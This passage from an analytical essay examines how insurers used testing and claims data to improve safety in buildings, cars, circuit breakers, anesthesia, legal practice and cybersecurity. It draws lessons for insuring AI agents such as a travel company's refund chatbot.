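Insurers can check some of these inspections against claims. Another insurer-funded institute uses its FORTIFIED building standards to certify houses that can withstand high winds and hail. Crawford and Goh cite a study of Alabama homes after Hurricane Sally, in which FORTIFIED construction reduced the frequency of losses by at least 55% and the loss ratio by at least 51%. This is strong evidence that the standard measures something insurers pay for, though unusually careful owners may account for part of the difference. Alabama law nevertheless requires insurers to give discounts to coastal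 homes that meet the standard, rather than relying on insurers to pass on the savings.

Trout and colleagues want advisory bodies to write a similar rating schedule for AI agents. Someone could draft the checklist fairly quickly, but without decades of claims to check against, it would be hard to decide how many points a safeguard deserves and how much each point should take off the premium.

### Crash tests and crash records

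Car insurers have come closer to combining tests with loss data. In 1959 three associations representing 80% of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compiles insurers' claims by make and model. Insurers can therefore see how a car did in a laboratory crash and how often its owners file claims.

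Crash records have also influenced which tests IIHS runs. By 2012 nearly every car did well in its main frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. An IIHS study of frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars found that about a quarter involved only the front corner. IIHS therefore added a repeatable version of these crashes, the "small overlap" test, in which 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. UL's woodstove standard, by contrast, omitted a leading cause of fires.

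Carmakers responded quickly. Only about 10% of the cars in the first tests earned a good rating, and now almost all do. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared the ratings with deaths in police-reported frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal.

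The ratings pass this test of predictive validity, but they may not explain the whole 12%. IIHS adjusted for the type and weight of the car and for who was driving, but it does not list the car's age among the adjustments. Cars with good ratings were probably newer designs with other improvements. If corner crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the redesign helped only in those, deaths in corner crashes would have to fall by roughly 48% to reduce the total by 12%. That is possible, and a stronger cabin may also help in other frontal crashes, but the figure is large enough to suggest that something else contributed.

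Another error lowers the 12% estimate. Federal databases don't identify corner crashes, so IIHS had to count every frontal crash, including many that the test wasn't meant to represent. IIHS believes the benefit in corner crashes is much larger. Even with a precise physical test and a huge number of real crashes, it is difficult to measure how much safer a higher-rated car is.

### Good ratings on one side of the car

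IIHS ran its small overlap test only on the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many carry no front passenger. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

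The 2015 Toyota RAV4 was the poor performer. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. On the 2014 Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. Once engineers removed the bumper covers, the two sides of each car looked different. Two other cars, from Subaru and Mazda, looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger less well than the driver, so a visual inspection would have missed the problem.

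The carmakers did what the test rewarded, which was not clearly cheating, because IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more cars sooner. IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. It noted that other countries run that test on the driver's side of right-hand-drive cars, so companies that sell globally have a reason to strengthen both sides. By contrast, no other organization ran the small overlap test.

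IIHS then added a passenger-side rating. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reported that none of the first group of midsize cars tested had a poor or marginal structure. The gap had lasted about five years, and IIHS found it by running a test carmakers had not designed for. AI developers can also tune a system to a known test, but changing the questions is much cheaper than crash-testing another seven cars.

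### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts off the current when it gets too high, before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of breakers with UL labels. In 1980 Reliance Electric, which had bought the company the year before, told the US Consumer Product Safety Commission that many of them did not fully meet UL's requirements. The commission's own tests confirmed this.

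Federal Pacific had apparently obtained the labels dishonestly. According to Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018), Reliance itself said that the company had got UL's approval through "deceptive and improper practices". A New Jersey court later held that Federal Pacific had violated the state's consumer fraud law by cheating on the tests, according to the notice to homeowners reproduced in InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*. Aronstein, an engineer who has campaigned for homeowners to replace the breakers, says this was possible because Federal Pacific's own staff ran the tests at the company's plant while a UL inspector watched. UL said it had not known about the fraud.

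The commission never determined whether the breakers caused many fires. In a contractor's tests for the commission, 51% of 122 double-pole breakers failed to cut off the current at 135% of their rating when one pole carried the load. At 200%, which Aronstein treats as the threshold for a fire hazard, only 1% failed at first, but 10% failed after the testers had switched them on and off 500 times. Reliance argued that household breakers never get such rough treatment, and that the currents they let through were too weak to overheat the wiring. Aronstein later collected 120 double-pole breakers from homes and found that 12% jammed or failed at 200%. This is good evidence against Reliance's first argument, although his sample came from people who had already decided to replace their electrical panels.

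The commission closed the case in 1983. CPSC (1983) explained that the data did not establish a serious risk of injury, and that getting enough data would cost several million dollars, when the commission's annual budget was $34 million. In 2011 the commission added a note stressing that it had never decided whether the breakers were safe.

The breakers had failed a well-defined test, but the regulator still could not say how the failures affected the risk of fire. Insurers might have found out at little expense if they had recorded the brand of breaker both in houses that burned and in houses that didn't. An AI insurer could avoid the same problem by recording which model and safeguards each customer uses, including customers who never make a claim.

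### Conditions that made the tests work

These tests worked best on products that stayed the same. UL's first standard, published in 1903 for tin-clad fire doors, is still in force, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023). A crash rating applies to every car built to the same design, and those cars stay on the road for years while crash records accumulate. But a model provider can change the travel company's refund agent overnight, and the old test result is then for a version no longer in use.

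The failures were also physical and fairly repeatable. Two laboratories with the same furnace or barrier should get similar, though not identical, results. Cheit thought that a woodstove might pass at 28 inches from the wall in one laboratory and need 36 in another. AI tests are much more sensitive to small choices. Gringras found that changing the question format moved safety scores by up to 20 points. Anyone would also call a burning wall a failure, but two insurers can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's vague answer counts as a false promise.

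It probably also helped that most of these hazards were product accidents. Trout argues that insurers have less to add there, because customers already avoid products that hurt them. If he is right, buyers deserve some of the credit that insurers receive for safer appliances and cars. Insurers could also then matter more for AI accidents that mainly harm people who never chose the product, but UL and IIHS offer little evidence about those.

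Finally, the insurers that funded the research together bore most of the losses. Safer wiring saves money for every fire insurer, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. This free-riding matters less when nearly every insurer belongs to the same association. By 1875 the NBFU's members collected over 90% of American insurance premiums, and the founders of IIHS represented 80% of their market. Trout and colleagues want insurers to create a similar research body for AI. But most insurers' exposure to AI is still silent cover, so they would first have to work out how much of the loss is theirs.

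## Malpractice claims and the monitoring standards of anesthesia

Anesthesia is probably the clearest case of loss data changing how a profession works. Doctors paid for the research and insurers contributed their claims files, whereas insurers paid for the electrical laboratory and the crash tests.

In the early 1980s anesthesiologists made up 3% of insured American physicians but accounted for 11% of the money paid to injured patients, and their premiums rose sharply. Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*, recalls that doctors had little national information on how these injuries happened. Severe injuries were so rare that they were hard to study even for several hospitals together, but insurers had files on hundreds of them.

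### Reading the insurers' files

*Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Ward, 1986) traces the idea to a lawyer friend of Richard Solazzi, who was then a trainee at the University of Washington. Solazzi and Ward read ten years of files from the insurer Aetna in Washington State, and their findings helped persuade the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) to attempt a national survey. The ASA's president started the Closed Claims Project in 1984 and gave it to a committee that Cheney chaired.

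Trout and colleagues say that malpractice insurers and the ASA began the project together in response to rising premiums in the 1970s. Cheney says that it began in 1984 and that the ASA paid for everything. The confusion may come from the database, which includes injuries from the 1970s. The difference matters a little for AI, because the insurers cooperated generously but did not take the lead.

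The project worked as follows:

1. The ASA asked insurers to open their closed claims, meaning those that patients had dropped, the parties had settled or a court had decided. A typical file held the hospital records, statements from staff, expert reviews and the amount paid. By 1999 the project had claims from 35 insurance organizations, and the companies it had recruited covered about 14,500 of the country's 23,000 anesthesiologists.
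2. Practicing anesthesiologists volunteered to read the files at the insurers' offices.
3. Every reviewer filled in the same form. Besides the injury and its cause, they judged whether the care was adequate and whether better monitoring would have prevented the harm.
4. An investigator at the project checked these judgments and sent doubtful ones to a colleague. If they still disagreed with the reviewer, three investigators decided together.
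5. The database left out the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers, so nobody could match an entry to its file.

### Misplaced tubes and missing monitors

Among the first 900 claims, the reviewers found 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anesthesia. Their doctors had responded appropriately, but six died and eight suffered permanent brain damage. A doctor who saw only one such case might have attributed it to bad luck. With 14 cases, the reviewers suspected that ordinary resuscitation sent too little blood to the brain in these patients, and they recommended giving epinephrine (adrenaline) sooner.

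The more common disasters involved breathing. In the first 432 files, Ward counted 29 patients who died or suffered brain damage because a breathing tube had gone into the esophagus, which leads to the stomach, and nobody had noticed. In 18 of these cases the doctor had listened to both sides of the chest, a check that should have caught the mistake.

Two newer devices could have raised the alarm. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, while a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. In a subset of 156 cases, reviewers estimated that such monitors would have prevented 20% of the complications, which accounted for $13 million of the $24 million paid out.

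A larger review, of 1,175 claims, reached a similar result. *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications*, in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, reports that reviewers thought extra monitors could have prevented about a third of the bad outcomes. Tinker, Dull and colleagues (1989) report in *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* that the preventable accidents cost 11 times as much as the others, and that the two devices together might have prevented 93% of the preventable ones.

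These estimates are probably too high, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended and could easily believe that an alarm would have saved a patient who died from lack of oxygen. Cheney says that closed claims can suggest hypotheses about prevention but can't test them. AI insurers have an advantage over insurers of surgery, where nobody can repeat an operation with an oximeter attached, because an investigator with good logs can rerun a failed conversation many times with a new safeguard switched on.

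### From findings to standards and discounts

The ASA's standards committee considered the project's findings when it wrote rules requiring oximeters during surgery and recovery, and carbon dioxide measurement to confirm that a breathing tube was in the right place. Cheney says the project supplied the only substantive evidence from the whole country, but doesn't claim that the rules depended on it. The Closed Claims Project also had close ties to the committee. According to *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021), the efforts of one small team led to both.

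The project probably did more to justify the later rules on particular devices than to produce the first monitoring standards. Harvard's anesthesia department also faced rising premiums, and *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology* describes how an investigation there led to monitoring guidelines that the ASA then promoted. By 1987, two years before Tinker and colleagues published their paper, a Massachusetts insurer was already tying discounts to the ASA's monitoring standards, although the project's early results were circulating by then.

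*Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists the discounts by state. The Massachusetts insurer, a state-controlled pool, gave doctors 15 or 20% off, depending on the type of policy, if they followed the ASA standards and used both devices where appropriate. A Kansas insurer offered 25%. A Texas insurer started at 6% in 1987 and later raised the discount to 25%. A Louisiana insurer made oximeters compulsory and gave 20% in return. Most of these offers fall within the 15 to 25% range that Trout and colleagues quote.

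The discounts were large enough to cover the cost of a doctor's monitoring equipment in about three years. In 1990 the Massachusetts pool charged $17,219 before the discount, so 20% was worth about $3,400 a year. An oximeter and a capnograph together cost $10,100, according to APSF's *Monitoring Seen Cost-Effective in Injury Prevention*. The pool had also cut its basic price for doctors who followed the standards, from $24,268 in 1988.

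Insurers differed in the proof they required. According to APSF's *Good News and Bad News on Safety*, the Massachusetts discount went to anesthesiologists "promising" to use the monitors whenever possible. An Alabama insurer also required anesthesiologists to document their use of the monitors.

Other doctors rarely got such offers. Several specialties asked the Massachusetts pool for similar relief, and it accepted only anesthesiology. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013), an academic comparison of several kinds of cover, reports that insurers are generally understood to price an individual doctor's policy by specialty and location and ignore efforts to prevent injuries. It also describes malpractice insurers as slow to take up patient safety and more interested in laws that limit lawsuits. One reason is that few injured patients make a claim, so preventing injuries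 saves insurers less than one might expect. The same would be true for AI insurers if most customers who received a false promise never made a claim.

### The missing denominator

The project had a count of the claims in its files but not of the anesthetics the insured doctors had given, so it had no denominator for calculating how often anesthesia injured patients. It also couldn't judge how well a safety check worked. Listening to the chest failed in 18 of the misplaced-tube cases, but doctors may have caught thousands of other misplaced tubes that way, and those patients had no reason to sue.

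The project's best-known result has this weakness too. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) reports that death and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. Suppose there were 100 claims a year at first, 56 of them for death or brain damage. The share would drop to 32% if those severe claims fell to 21 a year and the other 44 stayed the same, in which case patients would be much safer. But it would also drop to 32% if the severe claims stayed at 56 a year and the milder ones rose from 44 to 119, and then patients would be no safer.

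Cheney admits that the claims can't settle this, although he thinks falling premiums point to a real reduction in severe injuries. The best evidence for the monitors is that claims for misplaced tubes and inadequate ventilation, which the devices can detect, fell sharply, while claims involving patients who were difficult to intubate stayed fairly constant. Better monitoring would not be expected to prevent the latter. If patients had merely started suing over smaller injuries, both kinds should have shrunk as a share of claims.

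Calculating how often an injury occurs requires a different kind of record from malpractice claims. When the claims left the causes of cardiac arrest in children unclear, the project helped set up a registry to which 63 hospitals and other institutions reported every case. They recorded nearly 300 arrests in more than a million anesthetics, or 2.7 per 10,000.

The Massachusetts discount program shows how misleading a claim count can be without the number of doctors it covers. The pool had averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. In the second half of 1987, just after the program began, it received six, none against a participating doctor, and over the next 15 months it received none. Turpin doesn't say how many doctors had joined, and if few had, six claims against the rest would be unsurprising. APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* also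 reports 27 major claims of this kind in the 18 months before the end of 1986. Either the two articles count differently or the program followed an unusually bad period, after which some improvement was likely anyway.

Trout and colleagues go further and cite a fall in deaths from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. They say that the project and the efforts of mutual insurers are widely regarded as a major cause. Unlike the claims figures, these rates account for the number of patients. However, the study they cite covers deaths from 1999 to 2005, so the 1970s figure must come from earlier research, which may have counted deaths from anesthesia differently.

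Even if the fall was exactly tenfold, the Closed Claims Project would deserve only part of the credit. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* mentions research on anesthesia errors in the late 1970s, an alarming television documentary in 1982, better-designed oximeters and more teaching about monitoring. Many hospitals would surely have bought oximeters without the project. It probably helped oximeters spread sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

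### Lawyers' professional liability

Lawyers' malpractice insurers also have claims data. Since the 1980s, a group of insurers linked to state bar associations has worked with the American Bar Association to collect it. In *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2015), Baker and Swedloff reported how often lawyers faced claims, which the anesthesia project could not do for its doctors. But their earlier comparison does not describe a single tool, like the oximeter, that would prevent the most expensive mistakes.

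Lawyers' insurers look instead at how a firm organizes its work. Some reportedly ask whether it has someone in charge of risk, checks new clients for conflicts of interest and controls its billing. Others barely adjust the price. The largest mutual insurer charged a flat rate per lawyer for a given amount of cover, but it refused to renew 20 firms' policies between 1992 and 2011. Policies often exclude risky activities, such as selling investments or going into business with a client.

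Legal errors are harder to classify, which is one likely reason for the difference. Anesthesiologists can agree that a tube was in the esophagus, and lawyers can agree that a colleague missed a filing deadline. But lawyers may well disagree about whether the colleague should have settled a case or represented two clients with competing interests, which the profession's rules sometimes allow if the clients consent. Insurers can require lawyers to check for conflicts of interest, but they can't easily test lawyers' judgment.

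Lawyers may also resist being told how to work. Baker and Swedloff suggest that lawyers prize their independence, are good at finding ways around rules, and may exempt the partners who bring in the most business. They offer this as a question for research, not a finding. In a later paper, *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance*, Swedloff argues by contrast that firms actively seek advice from insurers and brokers, because insurance can't cover everything they lose in a malpractice case.

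A travel company's insurer can check an AI agent's promised refund against the written refund policy, much as a reviewer of anesthesia claims could establish where a patient's breathing tube had gone. But experts can disagree about whether an agent's legal or investment advice was wrong. Insurers will therefore probably agree on tests for refund agents long before they agree on tests for agents that give advice.

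### Conditions that AI insurers may not have

Anesthesiologists formed a single profession and performed similar procedures in every hospital. According to Posner, a claim reached the database about five years after the injury on average, but it was still relevant because doctors were still inserting breathing tubes. Companies replace AI agents much faster than that, so a claim with the same delay could involve an agent no longer in use.

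The ASA could also write standards for its members and bargain with insurers on their behalf. No single body does this for the banks, hospitals and travel companies that use AI agents. Physicians owned most of the insurers that first shared their claim files, and they stood to gain from safer practice and lower premiums. Commercial insurers competing to sell AI cover have more reason to keep their claims data private.

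Finally, anesthesiologists could buy the remedy. The project had less success with nerve injuries, which made up 21% of claims by the 1990s. Many of these injuries occurred even though staff had positioned and padded the patient correctly, and the reviewers could not recommend a way to prevent them. Insurers could similarly learn from thousands of claims that AI agents make false promises without learning how to prevent those promises.

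## Cyber insurance questionnaires and the security controls they spread

Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for AI insurance. Like AI insurers, cyber insurers cover software that changes quickly, and they had almost no claims to learn from when they started in the 1990s. They have judged applicants mainly by the proposal form, a questionnaire on which a company describes its own security.

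Early cyber insurers were more thorough. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) describes applicants submitting their security policies, intrusion test results and the résumés of senior staff. The insurer then thoroughly examined their networks, procedures and buildings. These inspections helped insurers tell careful applicants from careless ones, but they were expensive. Adriko and Nurse explain in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (2024) that many insurers now rely mainly on the form, especially for small businesses, whose premiums don't justify much investigation.

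### Questions on the form

Insurers in the regulated part of the American market must file their forms and pricing rules with the states. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) read filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California from 2007 to 2017 and found 34 distinct questionnaires. The median had 26 questions and the longest almost 70. Insurers typically asked about the applicant's business, the customer data it held, its past incidents, and its use of antivirus software, firewalls and encryption. They asked less often about two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

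Most insurers asked about the same subjects. The first three questionnaires covered 78% of the 118 topics that Romanosky and colleagues identified, and no new topic appeared after the 23rd. But the level of detail varied a lot. One insurer asked only whether the applicant had had a security incident in the past two years, while others asked several long questions about past incidents. Many asked whether the company had a security policy, but not what was in it. Only one asked how much the company spent on security.

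Questions about payment cards were much more specific. One insurer asked whether the applicant hid all but the last four digits of card numbers and whether it encrypted card details at the point of sale. The card industry already had a detailed security standard, so insurers could simply ask whether companies followed it. AI insurers will probably ask their best questions about subjects where someone else has already written a good standard.

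Adriko and Nurse compared 68 British, American and Australian forms, dated 2016 to 2023, with three security standards. The forms averaged 26 security questions, but some had fewer than five and one had 168. The simplest standard was Cyber Essentials, the British government's list of five basic protections. Among these, firewalls appeared on 84% of the forms, secure configuration on 69%, and control over who can log in to what on 60%. These figures overstate coverage, because a single question about firewalls counted as covering the whole subject. The forms covered governance and recovery from attacks less well.

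Some of this variation is reasonable, since insurers exclude different losses and specialize in different customers. Adriko and Nurse also cite earlier research on 24 forms from 2008 to 2016. On those forms, insurers asked more about protection against losses they would have to pay for, such as those from malware, than about basics such as keeping a list of the company's computers.

### How the answers affect the price

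Many insurers admitted in their filings that they had no reliable data for setting prices. One had received no claims in three years. Some copied their competitors' prices, and another borrowed its loss trend from insurance for people who manage employee benefit plans.

Slides by Romanosky and colleagues, published by the US Federal Trade Commission, show how an insurer priced a simple policy. The insurer assumed that 0.20% of its customers would suffer a computer attack each year, at a cost of $49,800 per attack. This made the expected loss $99.60 per customer. The insurer set aside 35% of the premium as profit, which brought the price to $153. Every customer paid the same amount regardless of its security.

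Other insurers did adjust for security. Of the 69 pricing schedules that Romanosky and colleagues analyzed, 39 used answers to security questions. One part of a California insurer's schedule depended on whether the company had an information security policy and whether it reviewed the policy at least once a year. Answering yes to both questions multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90, and answering no to both multiplied it by 1.10 to 1.20. On a $10,000 premium, the difference could be as much as $4,000.

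Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that most cyber premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry, so companies get little reward for improving their security. The filings partly support this. In one schedule, the base premium rose from $5,000 for companies with up to $100 million in assets to $45,000 for the largest, a far bigger range than the two security questions produced. But more than half of the schedules included some security questions, so it is fairer to say that companies get little reward than none. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) suggests that this hasn't changed much, since traditional underwriting still relies largely on industry, size, revenue and security surveys.

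### Ransomware and multi-factor authentication

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays the attackers. The attackers often log in remotely with a stolen password. Multi-factor authentication, which includes two-factor authentication, makes this harder by requiring more than a password.

Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers had not expected the rise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers competing hard for business have trouble making customers manage their risks, because a company that dislikes one insurer's demands can go to another. After the ransomware losses, insurers could be choosier. Multi-factor authentication became one of the minimum controls they broadly agreed on, and a company without it risked being unable to buy a policy.

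In IT Brew's *Want cyber insurance?* (2022), Jason Rebholz, the security chief of the insurer Corvus, recalled that a few years earlier a company could almost guarantee itself coverage by answering yes to two questions, about antivirus software and a firewall. By 2022, medium-sized and larger companies faced at least 25 to 50 detailed questions. The median form in the older filings already had 26 questions by 2017, which suggests that forms had not usually been as short as Rebholz recalled. The change was probably in how much the answers mattered.

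This is the best example of insurance losses producing a common requirement for software, and it took only a few years. It was easier than it would be for AI because the same kinds of criminals were attacking every insurer's customers, and because the remedy, as in anesthesia, already existed and was fairly cheap. AI insurers know of no comparable safeguard against false promises.

Insurers may also get too much credit for spreading multi-factor authentication. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, says that it became standard because insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s. The dates don't fit well, because few of the questionnaires filed up to 2017 mentioned multi-factor authentication. By the time insurers insisted on it, software companies and governments were recommending it too. Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to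 do more, think that earlier pressure from reinsurers and oversight bodies could have spread it sooner and lessened the surge in ransomware. It is hard to say how much difference insurers made without figures on how many companies adopted it because an insurer told them to.

Multi-factor authentication was at least a sensible requirement. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite an analysis of six data breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million people, which found that multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of them. So some organizations with enormous amounts of personal data still weren't using it properly several years after insurers began to demand it.

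### A wrong answer about multi-factor authentication

In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued its customer International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, and soon afterwards it suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that this authentication protected only the company's firewall and not its servers. It asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or treat it as though it had never existed. The manufacturer agreed later that summer, so no judge decided whether its answer had been false.

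The dispute shows that an insurer may learn little from a yes on a form. An applicant could honestly tick the box after setting up multi-factor authentication for email but not for servers. Schwarcz and Wolff say that questionnaires often miss such details of how a company has set up its safeguards. Cyber insurers had agreed on roughly the same requirements, but they had no common test for whether an applicant met them. An AI insurer that asked whether a person approves large refunds would have the same problem if the travel company required approval on its website but not in its phone app.

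Insurers have a financial reason to check the answers only after a claim. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models the choice as a game between an insurer and customers who may exaggerate their security to get a discount. For information companies, it uses a rate of about 1.5 incidents a year per 100 companies and a median loss of $170,000. If an audit costs $20,000 and the insurer has 1,000 such customers, auditing all of them would cost $20 million, while auditing only the 15 that have an incident would cost $300,000. A post-incident audit is worth paying for if it has more than a 12% chance of exposing a false answer and letting the insurer refuse the claim.

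This saves the insurer money, but by then the attack has happened. The threat of an audit may make customers more honest, and some may fix their security so they can truthfully say yes. Others may not realize their answer is wrong. An AI insurer that read an agent's logs only after a lawsuit would likewise find many problems too late to prevent them.

### Scans and continuous monitoring

Over the past decade, cyber insurers have relied less on manual assessments and more on automated scans, which take only minutes and examine an applicant's systems from the internet, much as an attacker would. A scan might find an out-of-date server the applicant had forgotten. Some insurers keep scanning after they sell the policy and warn customers about new weaknesses, and some work with cloud companies that already hold much of the information on customers' security settings. Trout and colleagues consider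 this a major improvement on a form that companies fill out once a year.

A scan is also closer to a common test, because the insurer can run the same procedure on every applicant. But it cannot show whether employees would fall for a fake invoice or whether the company's backups would work. In a Geneva Association report, Pain and Romanosky say that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk, partly because they see so little of their customers' internal security. Customers also underuse insurers' prevention services, sometimes because they fear that what the insurer learns will raise their premiums.

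Scanning a company also reveals little about its suppliers. Pain and Romanosky report that intrusions through outside technology companies caused 23.3% of cyber incidents in 2024, up from 10.9% in 2020. AI insurers would have this problem from the start, since most of their customers rent a model from another company.

With permission, an insurer could test the travel company's refund agent by sending it questions through the public website, and repeat the test whenever the model changed. That would be better than asking the managers whether the agent is reliable, but it wouldn't show whether anyone reviews the refunds, and it wouldn't work for an agent that only employees can reach.

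### Which controls go with fewer claims

Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which security controls work best, even for familiar ones such as encryption and firewalls. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan looked for such evidence by comparing its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Hardening, which means switching off unneeded features and tightening default settings, had the strongest association with fewer incidents. The association was weaker for multi-factor authentication, which seemed to help mainly when companies used it for all remote and administrator access.

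If that result is right, insurers had been paying too little attention to one of the most useful controls. Adriko and Nurse found secure configuration, which is much the same as hardening, on fewer of the forms they read than firewalls. This would have been difficult to discover without claims data, so the comparison is some evidence that loss data can improve what insurers ask.

But a company that hardens its computers probably does many other things well, and those may explain part of the result. False answers could also have distorted the results. If some companies reported using multi-factor authentication when they had it only on a firewall, their insurance claims would make the control look less useful than it is.

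An insurer can also find measures that predict losses but don't help prevent them. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* found that several measures based on a company's customer reviews were significantly related to its cyber risk. Perhaps badly run companies treat customers poorly and neglect security. An insurer could reasonably use reviews to set prices, but better reviews wouldn't make a company harder to hack. A test of AI agents could have the same flaw if careful companies scored well on it for reasons that had little to do with what it measured.

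### Lawyers and missing forensic reports

Insurers should be able to learn which controls work by investigating each attack. When a customer reports a breach, the insurer usually calls in a lawyer, known as a breach coach, from an approved list, and the lawyer brings in the technical investigators. Because a lawyer directs the investigation, the customer can argue that the findings are privileged, so people suing it have no right to see them.

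After a cyberattack, a court may overrule the company's objections and order it to hand over a written report of the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff, who have studied this problem with the cyber insurance researcher Daniel Woods, say that lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, in case the information helps the other side in a lawsuit. The insurer pays for the investigation but may never find out why the attack succeeded. Its claims file might list a $400,000 ransom and $150,000 in legal fees, but not whether the attackers got past multi-factor authentication or found it switched off.

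The anesthesia project largely avoided this problem by studying closed claims. A cyber insurer could also wait until a lawsuit ended, but that would help only if someone had written the report.

Trout and colleagues agree that companies sometimes bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They want insurers to encourage or require a structured report before settling a major AI claim, and governments to change the court rules that make such reports dangerous to write. Insurers could ask for the reports without waiting for governments, but a report might help injured customers win larger damages, which the insurer would then have to pay. Without some legal protection, insurers will probably still prefer a smaller payout to better documentation.

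Cyber insurers were also slow to share the data they did have. In 2021, more than two decades after the first cyber policies, several large insurers formed CyberAcuView, a company that combines its members' data and gives them the analysis. Trout and colleagues point out that exemptions from American competition law had allowed insurers to pool loss data, but that insurers do not always use these exemptions.

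Pooling data makes it easier to count rare events, but CyberAcuView can't supply facts that its members' lawyers never wrote down. Demand for better data evidently persists. *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* (Livesay, 2025) describes a plan by the research organization RAND to collect incident data as part of government support for insurance against catastrophic cyberattacks.

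### Whether insured companies became more secure

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall exposure to attacks. Besides the problems with data and questionnaires, insurers worried that brokers and customers would go elsewhere if the assessment was too intrusive. In this account, insurers mostly helped customers limit their legal liability after an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) similarly found that most policies encourage customers to manage the consequences of attacks.

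Cyber insurance may even attract some crime, because attackers can expect an insured victim to have money for a ransom. Trout and colleagues accept that this works against insurers' efforts to improve security. It should matter less for AI insurance, since no attacker profits when an agent invents a refund policy. It could still matter where criminals can trick an agent into sending them money.

Schwarcz and Wolff give good reasons to think insurers had little effect, but they do not measure how secure the same companies would have been without insurance. Adriko and Nurse cite interviews with Swedish security professionals that found insurers there did impose security requirements. The spread of multi-factor authentication also shows that insurers were sometimes demanding.

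Trout and colleagues reply with the loss ratios of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. In 2019, the best-performing quarter of these groups had an average loss ratio 53 percentage points lower than the worst-performing quarter. The gap grew to 74 points in 2020, as ransomware claims surged. They take this as a sign that careful underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims.

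However, the insurers were sorted by loss ratio, so the best quarter was bound to have lower ratios than the worst. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers have an average loss ratio of 50%, and luck alone produces a standard deviation of 20 points. The five luckiest would average about 26% and the five unluckiest about 74%, a gap of almost 50 points. The growth of the gap in 2020 isn't clear evidence of differences in skill either, because a few very large ransomware claims would have increased the role of luck.

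An insurer can also lower its loss ratio without preventing any attacks. If it pays $4 million in claims and raises its premiums from $8 million to $10 million, the ratio falls from 50% to 40%. Turning away hospitals or other frequent targets can have a similar effect. Trout and colleagues say that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such large differences, and note that Corvus and Beazley, two specialists that help customers with security, report low loss ratios. This is better evidence because these insurers can be identified by what they do, but an insurer with a low loss ratio is also more likely to advertise it. A more convincing test would pick out the insurers that offer such help in advance and compare their claims per customer with other insurers' over several years.

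Their other evidence comes from Germany, where cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured businesses over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. They take these figures from a report by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance.

Insurance may explain some of it, but insured companies may also have had better security to begin with, and insurers may have dropped some of the riskiest ones after the ransomware losses. Suppose an insurer covers 50 careful companies that lose $10,000 a year each and 50 careless ones that lose $30,000 each. If it drops the careless ones, its customers' average loss falls from $20,000 to $10,000, although no company has become more secure. But if the 70% refers to total losses and more companies bought insurance during those years, the typical insured company's losses rose by less than 70%, which would strengthen the comparison.

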